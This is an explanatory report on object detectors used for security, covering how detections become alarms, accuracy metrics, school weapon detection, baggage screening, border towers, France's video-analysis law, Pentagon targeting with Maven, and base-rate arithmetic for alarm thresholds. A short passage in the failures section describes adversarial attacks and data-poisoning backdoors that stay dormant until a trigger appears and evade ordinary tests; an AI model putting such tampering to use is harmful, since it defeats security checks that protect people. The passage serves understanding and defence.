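# Object detectors in security and surveillance: uses, failures and the risk of backdoors

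## How an object detector turns camera images into an alarm

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of the objects it finds. Each entry has a location, a class such as "person" or "knife", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Security bodies use detectors to search video and scanner images for weapons, intruders, vehicles and prohibited items, mostly because there are too many images for people to check well. Dumitru and Spînu point out in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) that the world has more than a billion surveillance cameras, that an operator in a traditional control room watches dozens of streams at once, and that people get much worse at noticing events after a fairly short time.

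The detector is one step in a chain that ends with an alarm reaching a guard. In most of these steps, somebody has chosen a number that affects which threats the system misses.

### From video frame to alarm

Dumitru and Spînu, who work at Romania's Military Technical Academy, built an open-source system that runs weapon detection alongside fire detection, number-plate reading, face recognition and action recognition. In their system, a camera sends video over the network, and software copies single frames from it and queues them for the detector. If the queue fills up, the software drops incoming frames, so the detector misses some moments.

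Detectors usually work on a shrunken copy of the frame, commonly 640 by 640 pixels. A pistol 60 pixels long in a frame 1,920 pixels wide is then only 20 pixels long, which leaves the network little detail to work with.

The network turns the pixels into candidate bounding boxes. A bounding box is a rectangle around an object, stored as four numbers, two for its position and one each for its height and width. There are far more candidates than objects. The conventional version of YOLO26, a current detector described in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), produces 8,400 candidates per image. One person may have many nearly identical boxes.

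Non-maximum suppression removes duplicate boxes. The software keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats the process with the next-highest-scoring box that remains. If two people stand close together in a crowd, the software may delete the second person's box as a duplicate of the first. Some newer detectors can skip this step. YOLO26 has a second output that gives one box per object, up to 300 per image, although Jocher and colleagues say the older method is typically slightly more accurate.

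Each surviving box carries a confidence score. A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right only if the detector is calibrated. Calibration often breaks down on images unlike the training data, according to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that neural detectors are miscalibrated even on familiar data. The review also notes that a missed object has no score, since there is no box to attach one to. Similarly, *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that detectors give no explicit measure of uncertainty for the areas where they report nothing. An empty screen therefore means only that no box scored high enough, and the area may still contain an object.

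The system passes on a detection only if its score is above the alarm threshold. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) notes that evaluations commonly fix this threshold at 0.3 or 0.5. Dumitru and Spînu use 0.7 for weapons. The right value depends heavily on how rare real threats are.

A single frame is weak evidence, so most video systems also compare frames. The usual method, tracking-by-detection, runs the detector on each frame separately, then uses a second program to link the boxes by movement and appearance so that each person keeps one identity. Dumitru and Spînu's weapon module uses a simpler rule, counting a weapon only if it appears in overlapping boxes over several frames. They tested this kind of confirmation for fire and smoke on 49 video clips. It reduced the number of harmless clips that raised a false alarm from 13 of 25 to one, while detection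 of real fires and smoke fell from all 24 clips to 23. The gain is large, but the test was small, and confirmation could well miss more weapons that are visible for only half a second.

Finally, the software logs the event, holds back repeat alarms about the same subject on the same camera, and shows the operator the frame with the box drawn on it. Processing takes under 100 milliseconds per frame on a laptop graphics card. The operator must then look at the picture and decide whether to ignore the alarm, send a guard or call the police.

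### Overlap, precision, recall and mAP

Testers decide whether a detection is correct by comparing its box with a hand-drawn one. They measure the overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose the hand-drawn box around a rifle is 100 pixels wide and 40 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far right. The boxes share 3,200 pixels and together cover 4,800, so the IoU is 0.67. The detection is correct under the most common rule, which requires an IoU of at least 0.5. If the tester requires 0.75, the same box counts as a false detection and the rifle counts as missed.

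Precision is the share of detections that are correct. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Imagine a test set containing four weapons, on which a detector returns five boxes:

| Confidence score | What was in the box | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | weapon | 100% | 25% |
| 0.90 | weapon | 100% | 50% |
| 0.75 | umbrella | 67% | 50% |
| 0.60 | weapon | 75% | 75% |
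| 0.40 | telephone | 60% | 75% |

With the alarm threshold at 0.8, the system raises two alarms, both correct, and misses two weapons. At 0.5 it raises four alarms, one of them false, and misses one weapon. Average precision (AP) summarises the table in one number. In its simplest form, it is the average of the precision at the point where each weapon was detected, with zero for any weapon never detected: (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average AP over all classes, although many authors write "AP" for both. The label mAP@0.5 means that a detection needed an overlap of at least 0.5 to count as correct. The stricter mAP@0.5:0.95 averages the results for ten overlap requirements from 0.5 to 0.95.

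mAP is the usual headline figure for a detector, and buyers should be careful with it. It summarises performance over all thresholds, while an installed system runs at one. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, object that AP takes no account of calibration, which can make a high-scoring model hard to use, and they therefore judge their own model mainly on predictions that score above 0.5.

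The measure also depends on how closely the boxes fit, which may not matter much. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) shows a military vehicle that a detector found but boxed without its gun barrel. This lowered the overlap score, but an operator would still have had the warning. Dumitru and Spînu's weapon detector scores 0.943 on mAP@0.5 but only 0.696 on the stricter version.

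The detector had a precision of 94.3% and a recall of 90.2% on 2,191 test images, only 444 of which had no weapon in them. Almost no frames from a real camera show a weapon, so there are far more chances for a false alarm, and precision at the same threshold would be much lower.

### The main families of detector

In two-stage detectors, of which Faster R-CNN is the best known, one part of the network proposes regions that seem to contain an object, and another part classifies each region and adjusts its box. These detectors were the most accurate for years, but they are slow. They remain common in research. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on Faster R-CNN and on YOLOv5, a model from 2020. When reading research on attacks, it helps to check how old the tested detectors are.

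One-stage detectors skip the proposals and predict boxes and classes across the whole image in a single pass. The main example is the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") series, which began in 2016. Earlier versions adjusted preset box shapes called anchors, while many recent ones predict the box directly. One-stage detectors are appealing because they are fast, including on small processors inside or near the camera.

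Transformer detectors descend from DETR. They start with a fixed number of slots, called queries, and each query ends up describing one object or nothing. Training pairs every real object with exactly one query, so the network learns not to produce duplicates and needs no non-maximum suppression. DETR was poor on small objects, and many early successors were too slow for live video, but newer models have improved on both. *RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025) reports the first real-time detector to pass 60 AP on COCO, the standard benchmark of everyday photographs. The largest YOLO26 model reaches 57.5.

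YOLO still seems to be the default detector in 2026. Jocher and colleagues call it the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry. They work for Ultralytics, which develops it, but Dumitru and Spînu also say it dominates real-time detection. It is harder to find out which detectors commercial security products use, because most of these products are closed-source.

Defence organisations are evaluating both families of detector. Liezenga and colleagues, whose group includes TNO, Fraunhofer, Kongsberg, Rheinmetall and Hensoldt, tested six YOLO versions and two transformer detectors on military footage that could not have been in any of the models' training data. The transformer RT-DETR had the highest AP@0.5, at 29.3%, and the best conventional YOLO reached 24.5%. On small objects filmed from the air, no model scored above 10% on the stricter measure.

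### Open-vocabulary detectors

A conventional detector finds only the classes fixed in its training. Adding "drone" means collecting pictures of drones and training the detector again. An open-vocabulary detector takes the class as text, so "the class list becomes a list of words" (*Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, 2026). One network turns the words into a list of numbers, another does the same for regions of the image, and a close match between the two lists counts as a detection. Open-vocabulary detectors include Grounding DINO, YOLO-World, YOLOE-26 and Meta's SAM 3.

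This lets security users search for something new the same afternoon, but the results are uneven. Carion and colleagues report that SAM 3 scores 56.4 AP on COCO without having trained on it, but 15.2 on a collection of specialised datasets, rising to 36.5 after training on ten examples. The wording of the search also affects accuracy. In *WasteBench* (2026), a test on images of rubbish, YOLOE scored an average mAP of 0.005 with the datasets' own labels and 0.070 with plainer nouns.

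The list of words given to a detector can also change what it finds. In *The Cost of Omission*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked for bowls but not vases, and a vase was labelled as a bowl. Cutting the list from 80 classes to eight lowered one detector's AP@0.5 by 16.2 points. The problem occurs mainly in detectors that mix the text into the image processing, and hardly affects those that process the image independently of the text. If the same pattern holds for weapons, an operator who asks one of the vulnerable models only for "handgun" should expect it to label some telephones as handguns.

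False alarms vary just as widely between models. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) reports results on 4,400 forest images with nobody in them. At a threshold of 0.25, the detector GLIP wrongly detected about 21 people per image, while OWLv2 detected none. Extra training on the task cut GLIP's errors sharply.

General vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, can also draw boxes around objects. The two in *WasteBench* gave no confidence scores, so a user could not set an alarm threshold.

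### Training, pretrained weights and fine-tuning

A detector's behaviour depends on its weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts. During training, the software runs the network on images in which people have marked every relevant object, measures the error in the predicted classes and boxes, and changes the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over the whole dataset many times.

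Most security users start with pretrained weights, which somebody else has produced from a large general dataset, and fine-tune them by continuing the training on a smaller dataset of their own. Dumitru and Spînu began with a YOLOv8 model pretrained on COCO. They added 14,336 images from two public collections and merged all kinds of weapon into one class. They also kept pictures of telephones, wallets, banknotes and cards with no weapon label, so that the network would learn not to detect these objects as weapons. The finished detector therefore depends on Ultralytics' model, COCO's photographs and two other groups' images. These providers are part of its model supply chain, and a fault in anything they supplied could affect the detector.

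Fine-tuning can also make a detector worse. Liezenga and colleagues fine-tuned their detectors on drone footage of Chinese cities. One version of RT-DETR improved from 17.5% to 27.1% on military scenes filmed from the air, but fell from 26.9% to 18.9% on scenes filmed from the ground. They conclude that training on images from the intended setting is still crucial. In civilian work, Robinson and colleagues similarly argue that recent detectors are tuned so closely to COCO that they do worse on real-world data.

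### Finding a person and recognising a face

An object detector can put a box around a person and label it "person", but identifying that person is a separate task, called face recognition, which happens after detection. In Dumitru and Spînu's system, a second network converts each detected face into 512 numbers and compares them with the numbers stored for enrolled people. If even the closest match differs too much, the system reports an unknown face. A false face match also has different consequences from a false weapon alarm, because it points to a named individual rather than sending someone to look at a scene.

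### Three kinds of failure

From the control room, a missed weapon looks the same whatever caused it. The causes need separating because the remedies have little in common.

Ordinary errors occur when nobody has tampered with the model or the scene. For example, a fire detector reacts to steam or cloud, or a weapon detector misses a pistol that covers too few pixels. Better training images, a better threshold and confirmation over several frames help reduce these errors, and testers can estimate the error rate from ordinary footage of the site.

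An attacker can also deliberately deceive a sound model by altering the scene or the image. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks that hide objects from the detector, make it detect things that aren't there, or change the class it assigns to an object. Others aim to slow the detector down. These attacks don't change the model's weights, so the detector works normally again once the altered input is gone.

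An attacker can also tamper with the model itself, for instance by corrupting its training images, which is known as data poisoning. This can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears in view. Wang and colleagues stress that such a detector performs almost normally on ordinary images, which makes it hard to catch with the usual checks before deployment. Precision, recall and mAP are all measured on test images, so a tampered detector can score as well as a sound one if none of those images contains the trigger.

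## Where object detectors are used for security

The harm these failures cause depends on where the detector is used. At an airport, a false alarm usually leads to a bag search and a few minutes' delay for a passenger. At a school it can bring armed police, and in a war it can lead to a strike on the wrong vehicle. The setting also determines the sensor, the distance to the target and the time people have to check an alarm, so a detector that does well in one place may be of little use in another.

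### Visible weapons on school and public cameras

Weapon detectors for video look for guns held in plain view. They can't detect one in a rucksack or under a coat. Their value depends on how much time passes between a person taking out a gun and firing it. That may be several minutes if the person walks across a car park with a rifle, and almost no time if they draw a pistol in a canteen.

Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells software that examines video from a school's existing cameras. The company says more than 600 schools in 50 districts use it (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). That is less than 1% of the nearly 100,000 public schools in the United States, although other companies sell similar systems. Omnilert also markets its products to hospitals and businesses.

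Baltimore County in Maryland accounts for more than a quarter of those 600 schools. The county signed up in 2023, and Campus Security Today's *Maryland School District to Deploy Omnilert AI Active Shooter Solution* (2023) described the project as the country's largest of its kind. By spring 2024, the system covered all 165 of the county's schools. The district says it has connected more than 7,000 cameras, but the state's inspector general for education counted 9,500, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. The difference matters when estimating the system's workload, because every extra camera adds false alarms.

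The district allocates $560,000 a year for monitoring, or about $5 per student. That is $80 per camera by the district's count of cameras and $59 by the inspector general's. The full price seems to be higher, since The Banner reports a three-year contract worth $2.6 million, an average of nearly $870,000 a year.

Omnilert's staff first review any detection above the threshold, a service that Baltimore County bought instead of reviewing the images itself, according to Conduit Street's *Safer Schools* (2023). If they think the threat may be real, they alert the school's principal and safety assistants as well as the district's central security staff. The central staff either validate the alarm and notify the police, or cancel it. Other staff receive the messages only for awareness, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). In one case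 described in the update, a student at Kenwood High School was holding a bag of crisps, and the reviewers cancelled the alert within about two minutes. Police who aren't already on site take several more minutes to arrive, and a shooting can be over by then.

A missed gun is the more serious error, since many people can die. A lawsuit over the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville alleges such a miss. But false alarms are far more common, and each one carries some risk that police will point guns at a child. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, mentions a success, in a district whose system identified six real firearms. Maryland is still evaluating the technology. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025) covers the first half of a two-year study of how to detect weapons in middle and high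 schools. The study began well after Baltimore County had bought its system.

The main technical difficulty is the small size of the target in the image. If a wide-angle camera covers a strip 20 metres across at a distance of 10 metres, a 20-centimetre pistol seen from the side at that distance takes up 19 pixels of a 1,920-pixel-wide frame, and only about six in the shrunken copy that the detector works on. The pistol would have to be about three metres from the camera to cover 60 pixels of the original frame. A school with 7,000 cameras may therefore have much less weapon coverage than people would expect from that number, because most of its cameras were probably installed to show who was in a corridor.

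### Baggage and cargo X-ray

Airports X-ray practically every bag. The scanner sends X-rays through the bag and measures how much comes out the other side. Most machines use X-rays at two energies, which lets the software estimate what kind of material the X-rays passed through and colour the image to match, usually orange for organic material and blue for metal. Newer checkpoint machines use computed tomography (CT), which takes measurements from many angles and builds a three-dimensional image that an officer can rotate.

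Baggage screening uses two kinds of automatic detection. Explosives detection relies mainly on material. The software estimates the density and atomic number of each region of the bag and compares them with those of known explosives. American and European airports have long used it on hold baggage, with equipment that has to pass government tests. Guns and knives have recognisable shapes, so object detectors are used to find them. European regulators call these products automated prohibited items detection systems, or APIDS. They are newer than explosives detection, and at most checkpoints an officer still looks at every image, whether or not the software has marked anything.

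Real threats are rare at airport checkpoints. The US Transportation Security Administration screened about 904 million passengers in 2024 and found 6,678 firearms, roughly one for every 135,000 passengers. Most of the owners said they had forgotten the gun was there.

When the software or the officer marks a bag, the conveyor diverts it and a second officer searches it by hand, normally within a few minutes. Police come if there is a gun. The bag and its owner are still at the checkpoint, so a false alarm is quick to resolve, while a missed weapon goes onto an aircraft. A low alarm threshold therefore makes sense, as long as the queue stays manageable. If a lane handles 200 bags an hour and the detector wrongly marks 5% of them, officers have to do ten extra searches an hour. At three minutes each, these take half of one officer's time.

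Customs services scan lorries and shipping containers with much more powerful X-rays than those used for hand luggage, looking for drugs, weapons, hidden people and goods that don't match the declared contents. They scan only a small share of sea containers. A 2007 US law required every container bound for the country to be scanned by 2012, but the government has repeatedly postponed the deadline. Unpacking a container can take hours, so false alarms waste far more time than they do with hand luggage. Customs officers usually combine the image with other information about the shipment before they open anything.

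Baggage scanners are in some ways easier for a detector than street cameras, because there is no weather, shadow or darkness and the distance hardly varies. At roughly one pixel per millimetre, which is typical of these scanners, the 20-centimetre pistol is about 200 pixels long. Clutter makes detection harder. X-rays pass through the whole bag, so a knife may overlap with a laptop, a charger and a pair of shoes in the image, and it may look like a thin line if it is lying edge-on. CT helps considerably because the software can separate objects by depth. Detectors also tend to lose accuracy on another manufacturer's scanner, which renders the same bag differently, so an airport that replaces its machines should test the detector again.

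### Perimeters and borders

Along fences and borders, a detector mostly has to classify moving objects as people, vehicles or animals. Older sensors couldn't do this. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general concluded in 2005 that more than 90% of the US Border Patrol's responses to ground-sensor alerts were false alarms, caused by things such as animals, trains and local traffic. Detectors are appealing here mainly because they can filter out most of these false alarms before anyone drives to the spot.

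The towers that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) now buys use radar to scan the area for movement. When the radar picks something up, the tower turns a daylight or thermal camera towards it, and a detector on the tower classifies what is in the image. If the detector reports a person or a vehicle, the software sends an agent the picture and location, and keeps tracking the target. The detector only has to classify images of places where the radar has found movement, but it can't detect anything the radar missed.

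Anduril, which makes these towers, announced in September 2024 that it had delivered its 300th to CBP and that they covered about 30% of the southern land border. The US budget law of July 2025 provided about $6.2 billion for border technology, including vehicle scanners and more towers. CBP can spend this money on towers only if it has tested them and accepted them as autonomous, meaning that they use AI to pick out things that staff would otherwise have to find by eye.

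Ordinary perimeters, such as those around power stations, prisons, warehouses, military bases and building sites, are much more common. They use the same idea on a small scale, often with a detector built into the camera. (Several governments ban many public bodies from using cameras made by certain suppliers.) The operator draws a line or a zone on the picture, and the system raises an alarm when the box around a person enters it. The alarm's accuracy depends on the bottom edge of the box, which shows where the person's feet are. If a bush hides their legs, the software may place them several metres beyond the fence.

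A guard or a remote monitoring centre can normally check a fence alarm in under a minute and have somebody there in a few more. Border agents may have to drive for an hour over rough ground, so the system has to track the target until they arrive, and losing it is nearly as bad as never detecting it. In daily border work, false alarms are probably a bigger problem than missed detections, because each one can waste a patrol's morning, and a group that one tower misses may still pass another. But a missed person in the desert may be dying of heat, and at a nuclear site nobody would accept a missed intruder in exchange for fewer false alarms.

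### City cameras and large events

City authorities and transport operators want software to detect events as well as objects. In France, for example, the law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Olympics allowed algorithms to analyse security camera footage as an experiment. A decree that August listed eight events the algorithms may detect: abandoned objects, weapons, fire, a person on the ground after a fall, movement in the wrong direction, entry into a forbidden zone, crowd surges and excessive crowd density. The law prohibits facial recognition in the experiment, and later amendments haven't changed this.

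An object detector can find a weapon by itself, but detecting most of the other events requires additional rules. For an abandoned object, the software might look for a box labelled "bag" that has stayed in one place for several minutes with no "person" box close to it. For crowd density, it could count people per square metre. Errors in the boxes can make the rules give wrong results. If someone walks in front of the bag, the software may lose it and restart the timer. If non-maximum suppression deletes the boxes of overlapping people, the software will underestimate the crowd's density as it becomes dangerous.

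The French experiment has lasted much longer than the Games. Parliament first tried to extend it through a bill on transport security. The Constitutional Council struck out the extension in April 2025 because it was unrelated to the rest of the bill, as the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) noted in a later submission to the Council. Lawmakers then put an extension to 31 December 2027 into a bill on the 2030 Winter Olympics. *Amendement n° CL45* (Guitton, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) proposed an end date one year earlier but failed. In July 2026, Parliament passed RIPOST, a broad public-order act that moved the end date to 31 December 2030. The Constitutional Council upheld most of the act on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026).

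The final text published by the Sénat, the upper house, allows the software only for preventing terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. It has to work in real time and alert the competent security services. The permitted length of use depends on the place:

- At sports, leisure and cultural events, and other events at particular risk, an authorisation lasts one month and is renewable. This covers the surrounding area and public transport too.
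- At buildings and public places facing a risk because of exceptional circumstances, the limit is three months, again renewable.
- At buildings and public places permanently at risk, the software may run for as long as the authorisation for the cameras themselves.
- For cameras on drones and other aircraft, the period is that of the flight authorisation.

In every case, the authorities must suspend the authorisation once the conditions for it no longer hold.

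The provision for permanently exposed places is the biggest change, since it could turn a temporary measure for events into a normal feature of a site. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), which covers the act as promulgated, mentions only the three-month limit, so site operators should check the final wording of the provision, now Article 50, before they plan on anything longer. The interior minister has to list the buildings and places concerned, and had not published the list by early September 2026. The government's examples, in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 907* (2026), are an international summit for the new kinds of event and a tourist attraction for the new kinds of place. The government argues that the experiment needs more varied and frequent use before anyone can evaluate it properly. La Quadrature du Net opposes the technology altogether and sees the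 repeated extensions as a way of making it permanent in small steps. The experiment has had three end dates in three years, which makes this reading plausible.

Outside the experiment, French law is stricter. In its *Nice* decision, the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, ruled that the city could not run algorithms on cameras at school entrances, because the law that permits the cameras doesn't permit automatic analysis of their images. A system like Baltimore County's would therefore need a new legal basis in France. A bill introduced in the Sénat in May 2026 would allow algorithmic video analysis more widely.

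The users so far include the security services of the Paris transport operator RATP and the national railway SNCF. According to an earlier amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, both reported that they had the software only from spring 2024 and had not been able to reorganise enough to make the best use of its alerts. Real-time detection is of limited use unless the control room has a procedure for sending staff, who can reach the spot within minutes if they are already in the station.

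Whether a missed event or a false alarm does more harm depends on the type of event. If a crowd crush is missed, dozens of people can die, and operators may have only minutes to stop more people entering. False alarms about abandoned bags are also serious, because closing a station delays thousands of passengers. Lighting causes many of the difficulties in this setting. Socialist deputies, arguing in the Assemblée nationale for an earlier end date, pointed out that the software had mistaken headlights for fire.

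### Military surveillance and target finding

Armed forces collect far more imagery than their analysts can review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to deal with this problem.

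"Maven" now refers to both a set of computer-vision models and a software platform. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) runs the models, which find and label objects in satellite images and drone video. The platform, Maven Smart System, was built mainly by Palantir. It takes in those detections along with radar, intercepted signals and other information, and drew on 179 sources at US Central Command in 2024. It displays potential targets in yellow boxes. Within the platform, a user can check the label, choose a target, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result.

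Use of Maven has grown quickly. Defense Daily's *Maven Adoption Quadruples In Past Year* reported about 20,000 users, a figure from NGA's director that CSIS dates to May 2025. CSIS estimates roughly 80,000 users a year later by extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary made the platform a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system. NATO (2026) announced that its own version had reached full technical operational capability on 22 June.

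The detections go to analysts, who confirm or reject the labels, and then to commanders, who decide on strikes. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes NGA's director as saying that in one exercise the time from sensing a target to engaging it fell from hours to minutes. According to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*, the US Army wants a unit to be able to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. An army corps using the platform ran its targeting cell with about 20 people. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour equally, they would have 72 seconds for each one, which is enough time to look at a picture but not to find out who has been living in a building.

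CSIS states that, with Maven's help, the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, ten times what was possible before. It also suggests that Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour, but its evidence covers speed and staffing, not error rates. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes models that meet or exceed human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects, but gives no figures. Liezenga and colleagues independently tested standard detectors on military footage and got much less favourable results. NGA's models have much better training data, so the results aren't directly comparable, but outsiders have no good way of knowing how often Maven is wrong.

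The same object detector can find targets and warn of attacks, but the two uses call for different alarm thresholds. In target finding, a false detection is usually worse than a miss, because nobody can undo a strike on a civilian lorry. A miss is worse in surveillance that warns of an attack, because troops may die if nobody sees the launcher.

People may also review detections less closely. CSIS describes language models that take in thousands of detections, look for patterns over time and recommend what to do next. An analyst may then see only the model's summary. NGA also plans to supply its vision models for autonomous systems, where a vehicle or aircraft may have to act on a detection before anyone has looked at it.

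### What each setting demands of a detector

Targets vary widely in size and clarity. In the image from a border-tower camera with a two-degree vertical field of view and 1,080 lines, a person 1.8 metres tall and three kilometres away is about 19 pixels high. In a satellite image with 30 centimetres to the pixel, a seven-metre tank is about 23 pixels long. Detectors for these jobs must be good at finding small objects, and overall mAP on everyday photographs is a poor guide to whether they are. Objects in baggage scans cover plenty of pixels, but they can overlap, and the detector has to separate them.

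Changing conditions are the main worry outdoors. Street cameras operate in low sun, rain and headlight glare, and they film people in winter coats, so a one-week test in June misses most of the conditions that will cause trouble. Thermal cameras work at night, but people stand out less when the ground is as warm as they are. Conditions in an airport baggage scanner hardly change, so a short test there is more informative, as long as it covers the ways people actually pack.

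Uses also differ in how precise the box must be. A rough box is good enough in a school, but a perimeter system must locate a person's feet. Military users often need map coordinates, and a small error in the image can be many metres on the ground, so NGA lists better automatic location among its aims.

Training data is probably the hardest thing for a buyer to judge. Pictures of people and cars are plentiful, but ceiling-camera images of pistols are scarce, and governments keep many X-ray and military images secret. NGA has planned a data-labelling contract worth more than $700 million, which gives an idea of what a serious collection costs. Smaller buyers can't afford this, so they depend on suppliers or public datasets.

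| Setting | Target and sensor | Scale | Who acts on an alarm | How fast | Costlier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School and public cameras | Guns in plain view; ordinary video | Omnilert alone: over 600 US schools | Supplier's reviewers, then school security, then police | About two minutes to review, several more for police | A miss, though false alarms can bring armed police |
| Baggage and cargo | Guns, knives, explosives, contraband; X-ray and CT | X-ray on nearly all air baggage; few sea containers | Screening or customs officer | Minutes for a bag, hours for a container | A miss for bags; more even for cargo |
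| Perimeters and borders | People and vehicles; radar, daylight and thermal cameras | 300 Anduril towers at US borders by 2024; very common at private sites | Guard or border agent | Minutes at a fence, an hour or more at a remote border | False alarms at most borders; a miss at critical sites |
| City cameras and events | Weapons, abandoned bags, fire, crowding; ordinary video | Experimental in France until the end of 2030 | Control-room operator, then security staff or police | Minutes | A miss for crowd crushes; often a false alarm for bags |
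| Military | Vehicles, weapons, buildings; satellite and drone imagery | Maven: about 20,000 users in May 2025, perhaps 80,000 a year later | Analyst, then commander | Minutes from sensing to strike in one exercise | A false detection when choosing targets; a miss when warning of attack |

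## Setting the alarm threshold when threats are rare

Lowering the alarm threshold lets a detector catch more threats but also produces more false alarms. The ratio of threats caught to false alarms depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often a threat appears in the scenes the detector checks. Threats almost never appear on a school camera, so nearly all of a detector's alarms there can be false even if it classifies almost every scene correctly.

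### What share of alarms are real?

The choice of threshold depends on three numbers. The detection rate, d, is the share of threats that raise an alarm. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of threat-free scenes that raise one. The base rate, b, is the share of all scenes that contain a threat.

Out of N scenes, bN contain a threat, and dbN of those raise an alarm. The other (1 − b)N scenes contain no threat, but f(1 − b)N of them raise an alarm anyway. Dividing the real alarms by all the alarms removes N:

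share of alarms that are real = db / (db + f(1 − b))

This is Bayes' theorem, and it is easier to work with as odds:

odds that an alarm is real = b/(1 − b) × d/f

The first term is the odds of a threat before the detector processes the scene. The second is how much an alarm raises those odds.

A benchmark's reported precision is this same share, calculated with the benchmark's base rate, which was about 80% in Dumitru and Spînu's weapon test.

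### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are assumptions. A district has 7,000 cameras, about as many as Baltimore County's schools say they have connected. The detector checks one scene per camera each minute for 10 hours a day, or 4.2 million scenes a day. It raises one false alarm per million threat-free scenes, or 4.2 a day. That would be an excellent detector, since the average camera would produce a false alarm only once every 1,667 days.

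A gun is visible in one scene every 24 days, and the detector catches 90% of these scenes, which gives 0.0375 true alarms a day. There are also 4.2 false alarms a day, so the share of alarms that are real is 0.0375 / (0.0375 + 4.2), or about 0.9%. An alarm multiplies the odds of a gun by 900,000, but the share is still this low because only one scene in 101 million shows a gun.

Suppose human reviewers dismiss 96% of the false alarms and 5% of the real ones. That leaves 0.168 false alarms and 0.036 real ones a day, so about 17.5% of the alarms they forward are real. The district's staff would get about one alarm every five days.

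The false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate here. A detector that caught every gun would raise the share before review only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Changing the false-alarm rate has a much larger effect:

| False alarms per million scenes | False alarms a day | Real share before review | Real share after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42 | 0.09% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 4.2 | 0.9% | 17.5% |
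| 0.1 | 0.42 | 8.2% | 68% |
| 0.01 | 0.042 | 47% | 95% |

If guns are ten times rarer than assumed, the results in the second row fall to about those in the first. Nobody knows the base rate for a given district very well, so a buyer should do the calculation with several values.

A small test can't show which row a product belongs in. If a detector raises no false alarms in n independent scenes, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Dumitru and Spînu's test set had 444 images without a weapon. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on those, its true rate could still be 0.7%, which in this district means 28,000 false alarms a day. Showing that the rate is below one per million takes about three million scenes, or 100 cameras running for 50 days. In practice it takes more, because successive scenes from one camera are very similar.

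### The Baltimore County figures

In November 2025, Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education reported on Baltimore County's use of Omnilert. According to Matthews, the office found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that went on to the school district between November 2023 and November 2025 required anyone to notify the police.

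The inspector general's 1% covers alerts that had already passed review. The example's figure for that stage is 17.5%, while its 0.9% is the share of alarms that are real before review. If both of the inspector general's percentages apply to the same period, fewer than one in 2,500 of the objects flagged by the software led to a police notification.

The number of alerts explains much of the gap. The Banner reports that staff had received thousands of alerts since the district bought the system in 2023. If that means at least 2,000 in two years, staff received nearly three a day, compared with one every five days in the example. Those alerts were the 4% left after filtering, so the software must have flagged at least 50,000 objects, or 68 a day. The example would produce that many with a false-alarm rate of about 16 per million scenes. About 1.3% of the alerts left after review would then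 be real, which is close to what the inspector general found. Guns may also be rarer in the county's schools than the example assumes.

These estimates are rough. A single alert in October 2025 went to fifteen people, so if the "thousands" are messages rather than incidents, the number of incidents is much lower. The published figures also don't include how many real guns the software missed or the reviewers dismissed.

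### Were 99% of the alerts false?

Four students sued Omnilert, the county and the school board in November 2026, after police detained them because of an alert about a bag of crisps. Their complaint, citing the inspector general, claims that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), a blog post based on the Guardian's reporting, words the claim as "false positives that required no police response", which conflates false positives with alerts that required no police response.

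Matthews notes that some of the alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Suppose a student carries a realistic stage pistol to a rehearsal. The detector correctly finds something that looks like a gun, but the school has no reason to call the police, and the alert counts towards the 99%. So the inspector general's figure doesn't show that the software misread the image 99% of the time.

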